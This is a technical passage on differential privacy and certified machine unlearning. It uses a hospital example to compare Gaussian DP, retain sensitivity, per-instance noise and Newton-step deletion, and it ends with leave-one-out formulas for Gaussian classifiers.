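Noise with σ = Δ/μ achieves exactly this. The hospital's σ of 3.15Δ gives μ = 0.32. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the pair (0.5, 0.01) allows detection up to 34% of the time, but the exact limit, computed from μ, is 30%. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. They call μ = 3, at which an observer can hold both error rates to 7%, basically non-private. Substituting μ for Δ/σ in Balle and Wang's condition gives the δ for any ε.

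The gain is greater over several releases. Ten independent Gaussian draws, each shifted by μ, carry as much information as one draw shifted by √10·μ. Ten releases at μ = 0.32 are therefore equivalent to one at μ = 1, which gives (ε, δ) of about (2.3, 0.01). Adding up the ε and δ of the ten releases gives (5, 0.1).

*Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* argues that model developers should report μ instead of an (ε, δ) pair. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, despite its lower ε. The paper also examines a model trained by noisy gradient descent with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone does not rule out an almost perfect attack, but the model's μ was 1.57, which means an attacker would be wrong about one time in five. The paper adds that μ fits some algorithms badly, including randomized response,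 in which people sometimes give a random answer in place of the true one.

### What privacy implies for unlearning and stability

A differentially private model already satisfies the definition of certified unlearning for one deletion. Suppose the hospital trains with an (ε, δ)-private procedure A, stores no extra statistics, and answers a request to delete x by returning the model it already has. The learn-then-delete definition then compares A(S) with A(S∖{x}). Since S and S∖{x} differ in one record, differential privacy gives both required inequalities. The from-scratch definition is also satisfied, because deletion leaves the model unchanged.

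*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) states the result as a proposition and notes that it requires neither convexity nor continuity. The result therefore covers neural networks, for which the 2G/(μn) bound on parameter movement is not available. Heinzler and colleagues cite Sekhari and colleagues for the result that worst-case unlearning cannot fundamentally improve on differential privacy when the owner stores no side information.

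Differential privacy also implies uniform stability if the loss is bounded. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B. The expected loss on a case z is the area under the curve of its tail probabilities, so

Suppose A is an (ε, δ)-differentially private learning algorithm, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and the loss ℓ takes values in [0, B]. Then, for any fixed example z, the expected loss of the model trained on D is bounded in terms of the expected loss of the model trained on D′, since E ℓ(A(D), z) = ∫₀ᴮ P(ℓ(A(D), z) > t) dt ≤ ∫₀ᴮ [e^ε P(ℓ(A(D′), z) > t) + δ] dt = e^ε E ℓ(A(D′), z) + Bδ.

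Subtracting E ℓ(A(D′), z), which is at most B, gives

E ℓ(A(D), z) − E ℓ(A(D′), z) ≤ B(e^ε − 1 + δ).

*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) describes differential privacy as "simply a form of uniform stability for randomized algorithms". In *Learning with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2015) prove that differential privacy implies stability when δ = 0. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) give a version that includes δ.

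The bound is weak at ordinary settings. For a loss between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 allow a change of 0.66, and once ε passes 0.69 the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the change. Knowing μ gives a much tighter bound. At μ = 0.32 the output distributions are at most 0.13 apart in total variation distance, so the expected loss changes by at most 0.13. For the same reason, Ullah and colleagues' keep-or-mirror test would leave such a release unchanged at least 87% of the time, while making the deletion exact.

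Extra noise doesn't always make a model more stable. Boudou and colleagues studied training in which participants, some of them malicious, send noisy updates to a server. The server combines the updates using a rule that limits the damage from bad ones, but noise makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart. When privacy was weak, adding noise made generalization worse. It improved generalization only once there was enough noise to prevent malicious participants from detecting individual records.

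Leave-one-out stability does not imply differential privacy. The hospital's plain average over a million patients is very stable, but it is deterministic. Let W contain only the average computed with the patient's record. Unless her reading equals the average, removing her record changes the result, so the definition of differential privacy requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, and therefore δ = 1.

Wu and colleagues give a more extreme case. If the loss is the same for every model, every procedure has perfect stability of loss, however far the model moves. Adding a little noise to the model can't then make it private, because the distance to hide has no limit. Stability of the parameters does lead to privacy. For a λ-strongly convex objective whose loss changes by at most ρ per unit of movement in the parameters, Wu and colleagues prove that replacing one record moves the parameters by at most 4ρ/(λn),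 twice the bound for removing one. This is a bound on global sensitivity, so the owner can obtain differential privacy by adding noise in proportion to it.

"Revisiting Differentially Private Regression" tests output perturbation, which adds noise to a trained model, on medical records used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An earlier private method gave unacceptably inaccurate predictions even at ε = 5, while output perturbation gave accurate models at ε = 0.1. The reduced noise also made it easier to infer a genetic marker from a patient's dose and background. Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about whether a record was used, but it doesn't stop anyone from using an accurate model to infer facts about a person.

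### Protection that needs no request

A hospital that trains a model with differential privacy has a deletion guarantee in place before any patient requests deletion. The guarantee protects every patient equally, including those who never ask and the one with the most unusual reading in the data. The hospital doesn't need to work out how much each person influenced the model, and it can discard the training data.

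The guarantee holds however the model is processed later, whether someone turns it into predictions, compresses it or combines it with other databases. Any set of results from that processing corresponds to a set W of original models, and the inequality already holds for W. Dong and colleagues call this the post-processing property. It matters because the hospital cannot recall the copies it has distributed. Someone who keeps an old copy of a private model learns no more about the patient who left than the original limit allowed. By contrast, if the hospital deletes exactly and sends out a corrected model, the old copies still contain the old average.

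Leaving the model unchanged also avoids a leak that exact deletion creates. If the hospital publishes an average of 9 for four patients and then 8 for the three who remain after a deletion, anyone with both figures can compute the deleted record, 4 × 9 − 3 × 8 = 12. A private model needs no second release, so no one can make this comparison.

The deletion guarantee holds only if the whole pipeline is private. Wu and colleagues warn that if an owner tries several penalty strengths on the real data and keeps the best, the data has influenced the choice and the privacy proof no longer applies. The owner must choose such settings by a private method or without looking at the data.

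### Has a model that never changes deleted anything?

One objection is that when a patient asks the hospital to remove her record, the hospital leaves the model unchanged, so her reading still affects it. Suppose the true average was 9, the random noise was +1, and the hospital published 10. Without her, the same noise would have produced 9. Her reading raised the published number by 1, and the number stays at 10 after her request. Huang and Canonne note that differential privacy with ε > 0 leaves room for "memorization".

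Proponents of differential privacy reply that the published 10 is very weak evidence that her record was used. With noise of standard deviation 16, a value of 10 is only 0.6% more likely with her record than without it. A hospital that had never seen her could easily have published the same number, so readers can't tell whether her record was included. Proponents conclude that the model contains nothing worth deleting.

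This reply is good only when ε is small. At ε = 5, an observer may end up almost certain that she was in the data, so "we have already forgotten you" would be misleading. The reply also covers only the model. The hospital must still delete her row and any totals it kept without added noise because, as Huang and Canonne point out, differential privacy does not protect stored data if someone breaks into the server. The guarantee also weakens as more people leave while the model stays the same.

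The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of deletion. If the purpose is to stop others from learning about the patient, a small ε achieves it. If she objects to the hospital using her data at all, she would need exact deletion, because the model would still be computed partly from her reading, however well the noise hides it.

### The cost of planning for the worst case

The other complaint is that differential privacy adds more noise than necessary, because the noise has to allow for groups that look nothing like the hospital's four ill patients. A large dataset solves this problem for simple averages, as the million-patient calculation shows, but not for every learning task.

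Wang and colleagues describe an example from Chaudhuri and Hsu in which a learner must choose a cut-off between 0 and 1, with healthy patients below it and ill patients above. Without privacy, the learner can put the cut-off between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill one. But no differentially private procedure with δ = 0 succeeds on every dataset.

To see why, take many datasets of n records and pack each into its own tiny interval, with the healthy half just below the middle and the ill half just above. A good procedure must put its cut-off inside the dataset's own interval, say 90% of the time. Turning one dataset into another means replacing all n records. Under differential privacy, each replacement changes probabilities by at most a factor e^ε, so a procedure run on the first dataset must put its cut-off in each of the other intervals with probability at least 0.9·e^(−εn).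 The line has room for e^(εn) other intervals, so these probabilities add up to at least 0.9. That leaves at most 10% for the first dataset's own interval, so the procedure cannot reach the required 90%.

Real patients don't cluster in intervals of that width, and Wang and colleagues show that private learning can work when the data come from better-behaved distributions. But the example shows that the penalty for covering every dataset can be more than a constant factor.

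### Why noise can't simply follow the data

A natural way to add less noise is to measure how sensitive the result is on the actual data. The local sensitivity of f at D is the largest change in f that replacing one record of D can cause, and global sensitivity is the maximum of this over all datasets. For a median, the two can differ greatly. If about a thousand readings are spread evenly from 0 to 20, replacing one moves the median by at most about 0.02, but there are other datasets in which one replacement moves it by 20.

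Adding noise in proportion to local sensitivity breaks differential privacy, because the amount of noise depends on the data and so reveals something about them. *Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity* (Steinke, 2023) gives an example with the datasets (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2), which both have median 2. Replacing one record in the first can move the median by 1, so the procedure adds noise and publishes a number that is almost never 2. No single replacement in the second can move the median, so the procedure adds no noise and publishes exactly 2. The output therefore almost always reveals which dataset was used.

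Deletion procedures can leak information in the same way. Benarroch and colleagues fit their noise to the record being deleted, and they acknowledge that the noise level reveals how influential that record was, though not whether it was in the data. They limit this leak by allowing only a few noise levels. In their experiments, five levels would reveal at most 2.3 bits and require at most twice as much noise.

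Nissim and colleagues' solution is to let the noise follow the data slowly. Their smooth sensitivity is

S(D) = max over all D′ of LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)),

where LS is local sensitivity and d counts the records in which two datasets differ. A dangerous dataset nearby raises S a lot, and one far away hardly raises it. Moving from D to a neighbour changes every distance by at most 1, so S changes by at most a factor e^β. The noise for two neighbours then differs by a small shift and a small stretch, and half of ε pays for each. With β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), it is enough to add Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, of scale 2S(D)/ε.

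For the thousand evenly spread readings, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives a noise scale of about 0.65. Noise fitted to global sensitivity would have a scale of 40, large enough to hide the median. Noise fitted to local sensitivity would have a scale of 0.04, so privacy still requires about 16 times as much noise.

Smooth sensitivity helps averages far less. If readings lie between 0 and 20, replacing any one of them can change its value by at least 10. The local sensitivity of an average under replacement is therefore at least half the global sensitivity, so smoothing can at best halve the noise and barely helps with the means in a Gaussian classifier. For other functions, smooth sensitivity can be hard to compute. Nissim and colleagues know of no efficient way to approximate it for cluster centres, and for some functions the problem is NP-hard.

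Dwork and Lei introduced another method, propose-test-release, in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*. The owner proposes a bound b on local sensitivity without looking at the data. The procedure then counts how many records would have to change before local sensitivity exceeded b. Changing one record alters this count by at most 1, so adding a little Laplace noise makes it private. If the noisy count is high enough, the procedure releases the result with noise scaled to b. Otherwise it returns no result.

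With the same thousand readings and a proposed bound of b = 1, about 50 records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded the bound. If ε = 0.5 is split equally between the test and the release, the test passes when the noisy count is above 18.4, and it fails about once in 5,000 runs. The release then needs a Laplace scale of 4, a tenth of the scale required under global sensitivity. The method is cruder than smooth sensitivity here, and it depends on a good guess for b. But the owner only needs the distance to the nearest dataset that violates the bound, not a maximum over all datasets.

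Steinke favours a third method, inverse sensitivity, which is less likely to output an answer the more records would have to change to make that answer correct. Its accuracy is within logarithmic factors of the best possible on each dataset, but it is often too slow to run, and its error grows with the number of possible answers.

All three methods still protect every patient in the data, including those who never request deletion. A hospital answering one deletion request knows which records remain, and Heinzler and colleagues call noise calibrated to global sensitivity overly conservative for that task.

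## Setting the noise by the retained data or by the deleted record

When the patient with the reading of 12 leaves, a deletion certificate compares a run of the hospital's procedure that trained on her record and then deleted it with a run that never had it. Both runs end with the same three ill patients, so the noise doesn't have to hide those three. Differential privacy has to hide everyone, because it compares every dataset with all of its neighbours. Heinzler and colleagues use this difference to reduce the noise. They keep the (ε, δ)-indistinguishability test but measure sensitivity only around the data that remains.

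### Retain sensitivity

Let R be the retained set, f the quantity the hospital publishes, and m the largest number of records that one request may delete. The retain sensitivity of f at R is

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m permitted records.

Retain sensitivity keeps the retained data R fixed and varies only the records that might have been deleted. Global sensitivity varies R too, so retain sensitivity can never exceed it.

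For a median, the retain sensitivity can be much smaller than the global sensitivity. The retained ill patients have readings of 7, 8 and 9, with a median of 8. A fourth reading of 9 or more would move the median to 8.5, and one of 7 or less would move it to 7.5. With m = 1, the retain sensitivity is therefore 0.5, whatever the departed patient's reading was. If the retained readings had been 0, 0 and 20, a fourth reading of 20 would have moved the median from 0 to 10, a change equal to the global sensitivity. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the hospital needs noise with a standard deviation of 3.1 if it uses the retain sensitivity, compared with 62 if it uses the global sensitivity.

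Heinzler and colleagues prove that, for ε and δ below 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ(R) = RS(R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

certifies unlearning under the learn-then-delete definition. After the deletion the hospital holds the readings 7, 8 and 9 and computes σ(R) from them. The reference run trained on 7, 8 and 9 and then processed an empty request, so it computes the same σ(R). The two outputs are Gaussians of equal width, centred on f(R ∪ U) and f(R), where U is the set of deleted records. Since U is one of the sets Z in the maximum, the centres lie at most RS(R) apart, and the standard Gaussian formula does the rest. For an active method, the same proof applies to the distance that remains after the correction. Gaussian noise much narrower than this would fail for some deletion from R, because it has to hide the largest possible shift.

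Like noise fitted to local sensitivity, the same noise fails differential privacy because its width depends on the data and can reveal which of two neighbouring datasets the hospital had. This does not affect the deletion guarantee, which compares two runs that end with the same retained set and therefore add noise of the same width. However, the width may reveal something about the patients whose records remain.

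### Why the full dataset's own shifts do not work

Down sensitivity is the largest change caused by removing any one of the hospital's actual patients. Heinzler and colleagues explain that scaling the noise to it can't support the same certificate, because it depends on the deleted record, which the reference run has never seen.

The ill group's readings are 7, 8, 9 and 12. The largest leave-one-out shift in their average is 1, so the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 6.2. The reference run uses only 7, 8 and 9, where the largest shift is 0.5, so it adds noise with a standard deviation of 3.1. The published average is more than 9.3 away from 8 about 14% of the time after deletion but only 0.3% of the time after retraining. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the definition allows at most 1.4% after deletion.

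The mismatch disappears if the reference run uses the noise width that the hospital chose for this deletion. This gives a weaker, per-instance certificate, described below.

### When the retained data help

The gain from retain sensitivity depends on how stable the retained data are. With 1,001 readings spread evenly from 0 to 20, one extra reading moves the median by at most 0.01, and noise of 0.06 is enough. Smooth sensitivity needed a noise scale of 0.65 for nearly the same data, although that figure covers replacing a record as well as adding one.

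On some data, retain sensitivity offers almost no gain over global sensitivity. Heinzler and colleagues compared the two for the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lightest set of links that connects every point in a network. Adding a link can lower this total by at most the weight of the heaviest link it could replace, whereas global sensitivity is based on the largest possible weight. In a network of migration within Austria, where half the links have a weight of 2 or less and the largest weight is 28,010, retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude smaller than global sensitivity. In a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders, where most weights are near 12 and the maximum is 21, the two were almost equal.

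Retain sensitivity also tightens an owner's existing guarantees. Suppose the hospital had published its ill group's median with differential privacy at ε = 0.5, using noise of 62. The retain sensitivity is a twentieth of the global sensitivity, so that release already certifies this deletion at ε = 0.025, without new noise or a second release.

### Regularised models

For models that minimise an average loss, the retained data matter through their curvature. Let F_R be the average loss over the n retained records, with the penalty counted inside each record's loss. Let w_R be its minimiser and w_S the minimiser on the full data, which includes m more records. At w_S the retained gradients leave the same residue as before, the deleted records' gradients with the sign reversed. If no gradient is longer than G, then ∇F_R(w_S) is at most mG/n long. If F_R is λ_R-strongly convex, it follows that

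‖w_S − w_R‖ ≤ mG/(nλ_R).

The earlier derivation of 2G/(μn) used the curvature of the full objective. This one uses only the retained objective, so both runs can compute the bound. A bound that must hold for every dataset can use only the curvature λ from the penalty, which gives mG/(nλ). The retained-data bound is λ/λ_R times that value.

For squared loss, λ_R equals λ plus the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where the rows of X are the retained records. This eigenvalue measures how much the records vary in the direction where they vary least. For logistic regression, the eigenvalue is multiplied by about a fifth if records and weights have length at most 1. Without a penalty, the global bound is infinite, but the retained bound can still be finite.

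Heinzler and colleagues apply this to two active methods. Descent-to-Delete, by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, starts from the existing model, takes gradient steps on the retained data, and then adds Gaussian noise. Each step multiplies the distance to the retrained model by at most

γ_R = (κ_R − 1)/(κ_R + 1),

where κ_R is the largest curvature of F_R divided by λ_R. Higher retained curvature helps twice, because the starting distance is smaller and each step removes more of it. If the largest curvature is 1, halving the distance takes about 3,500 steps at λ = 0.0001 but only about 70 at λ_R = 0.005.

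The other method, from Sekhari and colleagues, takes a single Newton step:

w̄ = w_S + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇f(w_S, z), summed over the deleted records z,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F_R at w_S. If H changes by at most M per unit of movement, the remaining error is at most (M/2λ_R)·‖w_S − w_R‖². Inserting the bound on the distance gives

‖w̄ − w_R‖ ≤ m²G²M/(2n²λ_R³).

Two of the three factors of λ_R come from the squared distance, and the third comes from inverting H. The noise therefore shrinks to (λ/λ_R)³ times the level set by the worst-case bound.

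The table applies these ratios to logistic regression with λ = 0.0001 and a weight vector of length at most 1. The eigenvalues come from Heinzler and colleagues' experiments on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to a few random combinations of its pixels.

| Features after compression | Smallest eigenvalue | Noise reduction, model left as it is | Noise reduction after a Newton step |
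|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0251 | about 50 times | about 130,000 times |
| 25 | 0.0126 | about 26 times | about 17,000 times |
| 50 | 0.0002 | about 1.4 times | about 3 times |

In those experiments, a logistic model separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the certificates used ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. With small penalties, noise set by the global bound reduced the classifier's accuracy to near chance. Noise set by retain sensitivity kept accuracy close to that of exact retraining, both for the Newton step and, given enough steps, for Descent-to-Delete. Retraining is often most accurate with small penalties, so an owner who tunes the model normally will tend to choose one. With large penalties, the global bound also gave acceptable accuracy.

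Without compression, the smallest eigenvalue on the original pixels is close to zero and most of the advantage disappears. With squared loss, 50 features and a small penalty, even retain sensitivity could not restore the accuracy of Descent-to-Delete within 1,000 steps. The method also assumes that the owner still holds the retained data when the request arrives, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the sensitivities efficiently.

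### Fitting the noise to one record

Retain sensitivity allows for any record that might have been deleted. For the ill group's average, that means hiding a shift of 3 when the patient who left caused a shift of only 1. Benarroch and colleagues drop that allowance. Their certificate holds for one dataset D and one set of deleted records f. Let U_f be a deletion procedure whose noise the owner has chosen for this request. They require, for every set W of models,

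P(U_f(A(D), D∖f, f) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · P(U_f(A(D∖f), D∖f, ∅) ∈ W) + δ.

U_f appears on both sides, so the reference run uses the noise chosen for f even though it never saw f.

To choose the noise, the owner keeps a running tally for each record during training. Picture the actual training path and a hypothetical path without record i, both starting from the same point. At each step of gradient descent, the existing gap between the paths shrinks by a factor c or better, and the record's own gradient adds to it. With step size η, the tally is

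Nᵢ ← c·Nᵢ + η‖∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)‖,

where θₖ is the model at step k. At the end, Nᵢ bounds the distance between the model and its retrained counterpart. The owner stores one number per record, and full-batch training computes the gradients anyway.

Suppose the hospital finds the ill group's average by gradient descent on the sum of ½(θ − xᵢ)², with a step size of 0.1. A step on the three retained readings multiplies any gap by 0.7. Once θ has settled at 9, the reading of 12 adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to its tally at every step, so the tally settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1. The tallies for 7, 8 and 9 settle at 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These equal the leave-one-out shifts, and the hospital has obtained them without retraining.

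When a request arrives, the owner takes K more gradient steps on the retained data, adding noise at each one. The steps shrink the gap to c^K·Nᵢ. The remaining gap divided by the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy, and the owner sets the noise so that μ meets the target. In the hospital's case, five steps would cut the gap from 1 to 0.17.

This works for any smooth convex loss if training is deterministic. If training adds noise, the gradients are random and the tally has no fixed value. Benarroch and colleagues solve this only for ridge regression, where they can calculate the distribution of each record's error and bound the error with high probability. They include the probability that a bound fails in δ.

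They tested the ridge version on NYU-Depth, a set of indoor photographs with measured distances. They cut 150 photographs into 38,400 patches and described each patch with features from DINOv2, a frozen image model. They trained only the final ridge regression, which predicts a patch's distance from the camera. Training took 800 steps and each deletion took 80.

For five patches chosen to represent the range, the noise needed at ε = 0.1 ran from 3.8 to 38.2. That selection left out the 7% of patches with the largest gradients, and over the full range the extremes differed by a factor of 43. A uniform level that covered every patch in this dataset was 161.5, while the median per-instance level was 14.8. Only 433 patches, about 1% of the records, needed more than half of the uniform level, so this small group would have set the noise for all the others.

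The per-instance method was more accurate than differentially private training, but not always accurate enough to be useful. Without noise, the model's typical error on validation images was about 0.7 metres. After a deletion at ε = 0.1, the error on test images was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the representative patches, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres for differentially private training. An error of 3 metres is too large to be useful inside a room, so the per-instance method still fails for influential records at this ε. The experiment also deleted only single patches, whereas a person would ask to delete a whole photograph, which is 256 patches. The theory covers deleting groups of patches, but these results don't show how much noise a photograph would need.

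### What the noise level gives away

The certificate does not cover the noise level, which is the same in both runs by construction. Benarroch and colleagues assume that observers learn it, which is sensible because anyone who can retrain on the retained data can estimate it from the scatter of 1,537 noisy weights.

In a one-dimensional model, the noise level can be enough to recover the record. Suppose the hospital deletes the reading of 12 by adding noise to its average of 9, with a standard deviation of 6.2 times the shift that the deletion causes in the average. An observer who sees that the standard deviation is 6.2 infers a shift of 1. Adding a reading x to 7, 8 and 9 moves their average by |x − 8|/4, so the deleted reading was either 12 or 4. The per-instance certificate remains valid despite this leak. With many features, the standard deviation gives only one number about the record,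 not the whole record.

Rounding to a few fixed levels helps here, as in the previous section. If each level is double the last, the observer learns only that the reading was between 2 and 4 away from 8. Seven such levels cover all 38,400 patches. If two records share a level, an observer who knows the retained data can hardly tell which one the owner deleted, although the guarantee weakens from (ε, δ) to (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ).

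Benarroch and colleagues also show that no scheme can completely hide the noise level and keep the reduction in noise. If the level had to be (0.5, 0.01)-indistinguishable between any two records, even the least influential record would get the worst-case noise at least 60% of the time. Retain sensitivity avoids the problem because its noise doesn't depend on the deleted record.

The per-instance certificate also doesn't compare the deletion of one record with the deletion of another, and it doesn't cover a sequence of requests.

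### Predicting which records are hard to delete

Nobody yet has per-instance certificates of this kind for neural networks, but a similar tally is still informative. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) compute a privacy loss for each record from the size of its gradients during training. If training adds noise, this loss bounds the Rényi divergence (another measure of distance between distributions) between models trained with and without the record. They prove that the number of noisy fine-tuning steps needed to forget a record grows only logarithmically with its privacy loss. However, some of the distance never goes away, because the fine-tuned model has had more training than the retrained one.

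To test the prediction, they trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets and formed five sets of 1,000 images with increasing privacy loss. They then fine-tuned on the remaining images until the model came within 5% of a retrained model on measures such as accuracy on the deleted images and resistance to an attack that guesses which images were in the training data. Sets with higher privacy loss took longer. The ranking also held for ordinary training without added noise, where the loss is only a heuristic calculated as if a little noise were present.

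The average size of a record's gradient over training, which takes less computation to measure, correlated strongly with the privacy loss. On NYU-Depth, this average had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the noise levels that Benarroch and colleagues certified.

This helps an owner decide how long to fine-tune, but coming within 5% on a few tests falls far short of indistinguishability. The theory for groups is also weak. The bounds that Sepahvand and colleagues calculated for whole sets of images could not separate sets that took clearly different times to forget.

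### One Newton step or two

The Newton bound gets weaker when the number of parameters, p, is close to the number of records, n. If each record has length about 1, the records spread over so many directions that the average curvature in any one of them is of order 1/n. Setting λ_R to 1/n in m²G²M/(2n²λ_R³) makes the bound grow in proportion to n, so more data makes the certificate worse. Retain sensitivity doesn't help, because the retained data have little curvature too.

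Two papers analyse this case. Both assume random, well-behaved records and guarantee deletion for all but a small fraction of datasets, but they differ on how many Newton steps deletion needs. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds one step insufficient, even for a single record, when the owner adds isotropic Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with distance from the centre. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that one step is enough with Gaussian noise.

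The disagreement comes from different definitions of a certificate. The Laplace analysis requires every probability to agree within a factor of e^ε, with δ = 0. Gaussian noise can't meet that requirement at any width, because the density ratio between two shifted Gaussians grows without limit in the tails. Pandey and colleagues instead use Gaussian certifiability, which applies the test from Gaussian differential privacy to deletion, with ε in place of μ.

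Suppose a distance r remains after the Newton step. The noise needed to hide it has a typical length of √p·r/ε if it is Gaussian and p·r/ε if it is Laplace. With 2,500 parameters, the Laplace noise is 50 times longer. Either kind changes the prediction for a new record of length 1 by about 1/√p of the noise's length, which is r/ε for Gaussian noise and √p·r/ε for Laplace noise. After one step, r is roughly 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. When p is close to n, the Gaussian error therefore shrinks toward zero as the data grow, while the Laplace error stays about the same. A second step makes r small enough for the Laplace error to shrink toward zero as well.

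Simulations by Pandey and colleagues fit this account. They ran logistic regression with p = n between 500 and 5,000, deleted 1, 5 or 10 records, and measured how much the loss on new cases differed from the retrained model's. The difference fell roughly as 1/√p with Gaussian noise but hardly changed with Laplace noise. Their theorem also covers deleting more records as the data grow, provided the number deleted grows more slowly than n^(1/4). With a million records, that would mean fewer than about 32 deletions at a time, and logarithmic factors reduce the number further.

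The simulations set ε = 0.75 under both definitions, but this value gives different protection under each. An observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the deleted record at most 10.6% of the time under the Laplace definition and 18.5% under the Gaussian one. At a false-alarm rate of about a third, the Laplace limit is higher, at 68% compared with 61% for the Gaussian. An owner who wants δ = 0 needs the second step, while one who accepts the Gaussian definition can stop after the first.

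Both analyses assume that training reached the exact minimum, which may take gradient descent a long time. On NYU-Depth, Benarroch and colleagues applied a Newton step to a ridge model after 1,000 training steps. The Newton step would have been exact at the minimum, but here its certificate had ε ≈ 4,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The Newton step became competitive with their own method only after about 5,000 training steps.

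## How far one record moves a Gaussian classifier

The owner of a Gaussian classifier can use formulas to write down the model that retraining would give, and so doesn't need the error bounds that gradient methods require. These formulas were in use long before machine unlearning. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, gives them for software that read symbols on maps. He wanted to test a classifier on each training record as if that record had been left out of training, without refitting the classifier every time.

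### The mean, the scatter and the inverse

Suppose one class has n records of d measurements each, with mean m and scatter matrix S = Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, so its covariance is C = S/n. Let x be the record to remove, and let u = x − m.

Measure every record from m. The n records then add up to zero, so the other n − 1 add up to −u and have mean −u/(n − 1). In the original units, the new mean is

m′ = m + (m − x)/(n − 1).

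Removing x takes uuᵀ out of the scatter around the old mean. Measuring the scatter around the new mean instead takes out a further uuᵀ/(n − 1), so

S′ = S − (n/(n − 1)) uuᵀ.

For the hospital's ill group, the mean becomes 9 + (9 − 12)/3 = 8. The scatter falls from 14 to 14 − (4/3) × 9 = 2, so the variance for the three remaining patients is 0.67.

The remaining effects depend on how unusual x is for its class. The squared Mahalanobis distance,

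t = uᵀC⁻¹u,

measures this in units of the class's own spread. With one measurement, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so the reading of 12 has t = 9/3.5 = 2.57. In terms of t, the determinant and inverse of the new covariance are

det C′ = det C · (n/(n − 1))^d · (1 − t/(n − 1)),

C′⁻¹ = ((n − 1)/n) · [C⁻¹ + C⁻¹uuᵀC⁻¹/(n − 1 − t)].

A covariance matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so t never exceeds n − 1. The average of t over the records of a class is exactly d, so the class needs many more records than measurements to keep its typical t well below n − 1.

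### The change in the decision score

Removing x moves the mean away from x and shrinks the covariance in the direction of x, so the distance of x from its own class grows to

t′ = n·t/(n − 1 − t).

For the reading of 12, this gives 4 × 2.57/0.43 = 24, the same as (12 − 8)²/0.67. Leaving aside the class frequency, the score of x for its own class changes by

−(d/2) log(n/(n − 1)) − ½ log(1 − t/(n − 1)) − t(t + 1)/(2(n − 1 − t)).

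In a large class, the drop is about (t² + d)/(2n). It shrinks in proportion to 1/n and grows with the fourth power of the distance.

The hospital will mostly care about new patients. Let z be a new case with squared distance t_z from the old mean, and let c = (z − m)ᵀC⁻¹u measure how far z and x lie in the same direction. The new squared distance of z is

((n − 1)/n) · [t_z + (c + 1)²/(n − 1 − t)] − 1/n.

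For the patient with a reading of 6.5, t_z is 1.79 and c is −2.14, so the distance rises to 3.375. With separate covariances, her score for "ill" falls from −2.21 to −2.33. Her score for "healthy" rises from −2.60 to −2.46, although no healthy patient has left, because the frequency of that class goes from 4/8 to 4/7. Fauvel, Dechesne and colleagues (2015) point out in *Fast forward feature selection for the nonlinear classification of hyperspectral images* that the other classes change only through their frequencies. The patient is still classified as ill, but by a margin of 0.13 instead of 0.38.

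### A typical record, an outlier and a small class

The table applies the formulas to classes with ten measurements. The last column gives the change in the removed record's score for its own class, without the frequency term.

| Removed record | Records in class | t before | t after | Determinant multiplied by | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1,000 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.9999 | −0.06 |
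| Outlier | 1,000 | 100 | 111.2 | 0.91 | −5.6 |
| Typical | 12 | 10 | 120 | 0.22 | −54 |
| Any | 11 | 10 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Removing a typical record from a large class has little effect. It moves the class mean by 0.3% of a standard deviation and lowers the odds in favour of the record's own class, at the record's own position, by about 5%.

The outlier lies ten standard deviations from its class mean. Its squared distance is ten times the typical one, and its effect on its own score is about a hundred times that of a typical record. Removing it cuts its odds of belonging to its class by a factor of about 260 and reduces the class's variance in its direction by 10%. For an ordinary new patient, at squared distance 10 in a random direction, the score for the class typically changes by only about 0.05. A test on new patients could therefore miss most of the outlier's effect on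 the model.

In the class of 12, even an unremarkable record has a large influence because it contributes much of the covariance in one direction. Removing it raises its squared distance from 10 to 120.

With 11 records, deleting any one makes the classifier unusable. The average t and the ceiling are both 10, so every record must be at the ceiling. Removing one leaves ten points, which span only nine directions around their mean. The covariance is then singular, with no spread in some direction and no inverse, so the classifier can't compute a score. Retraining from scratch would fail in the same way, so this failure is a faithful result of the deletion, and the owner needs a different model.

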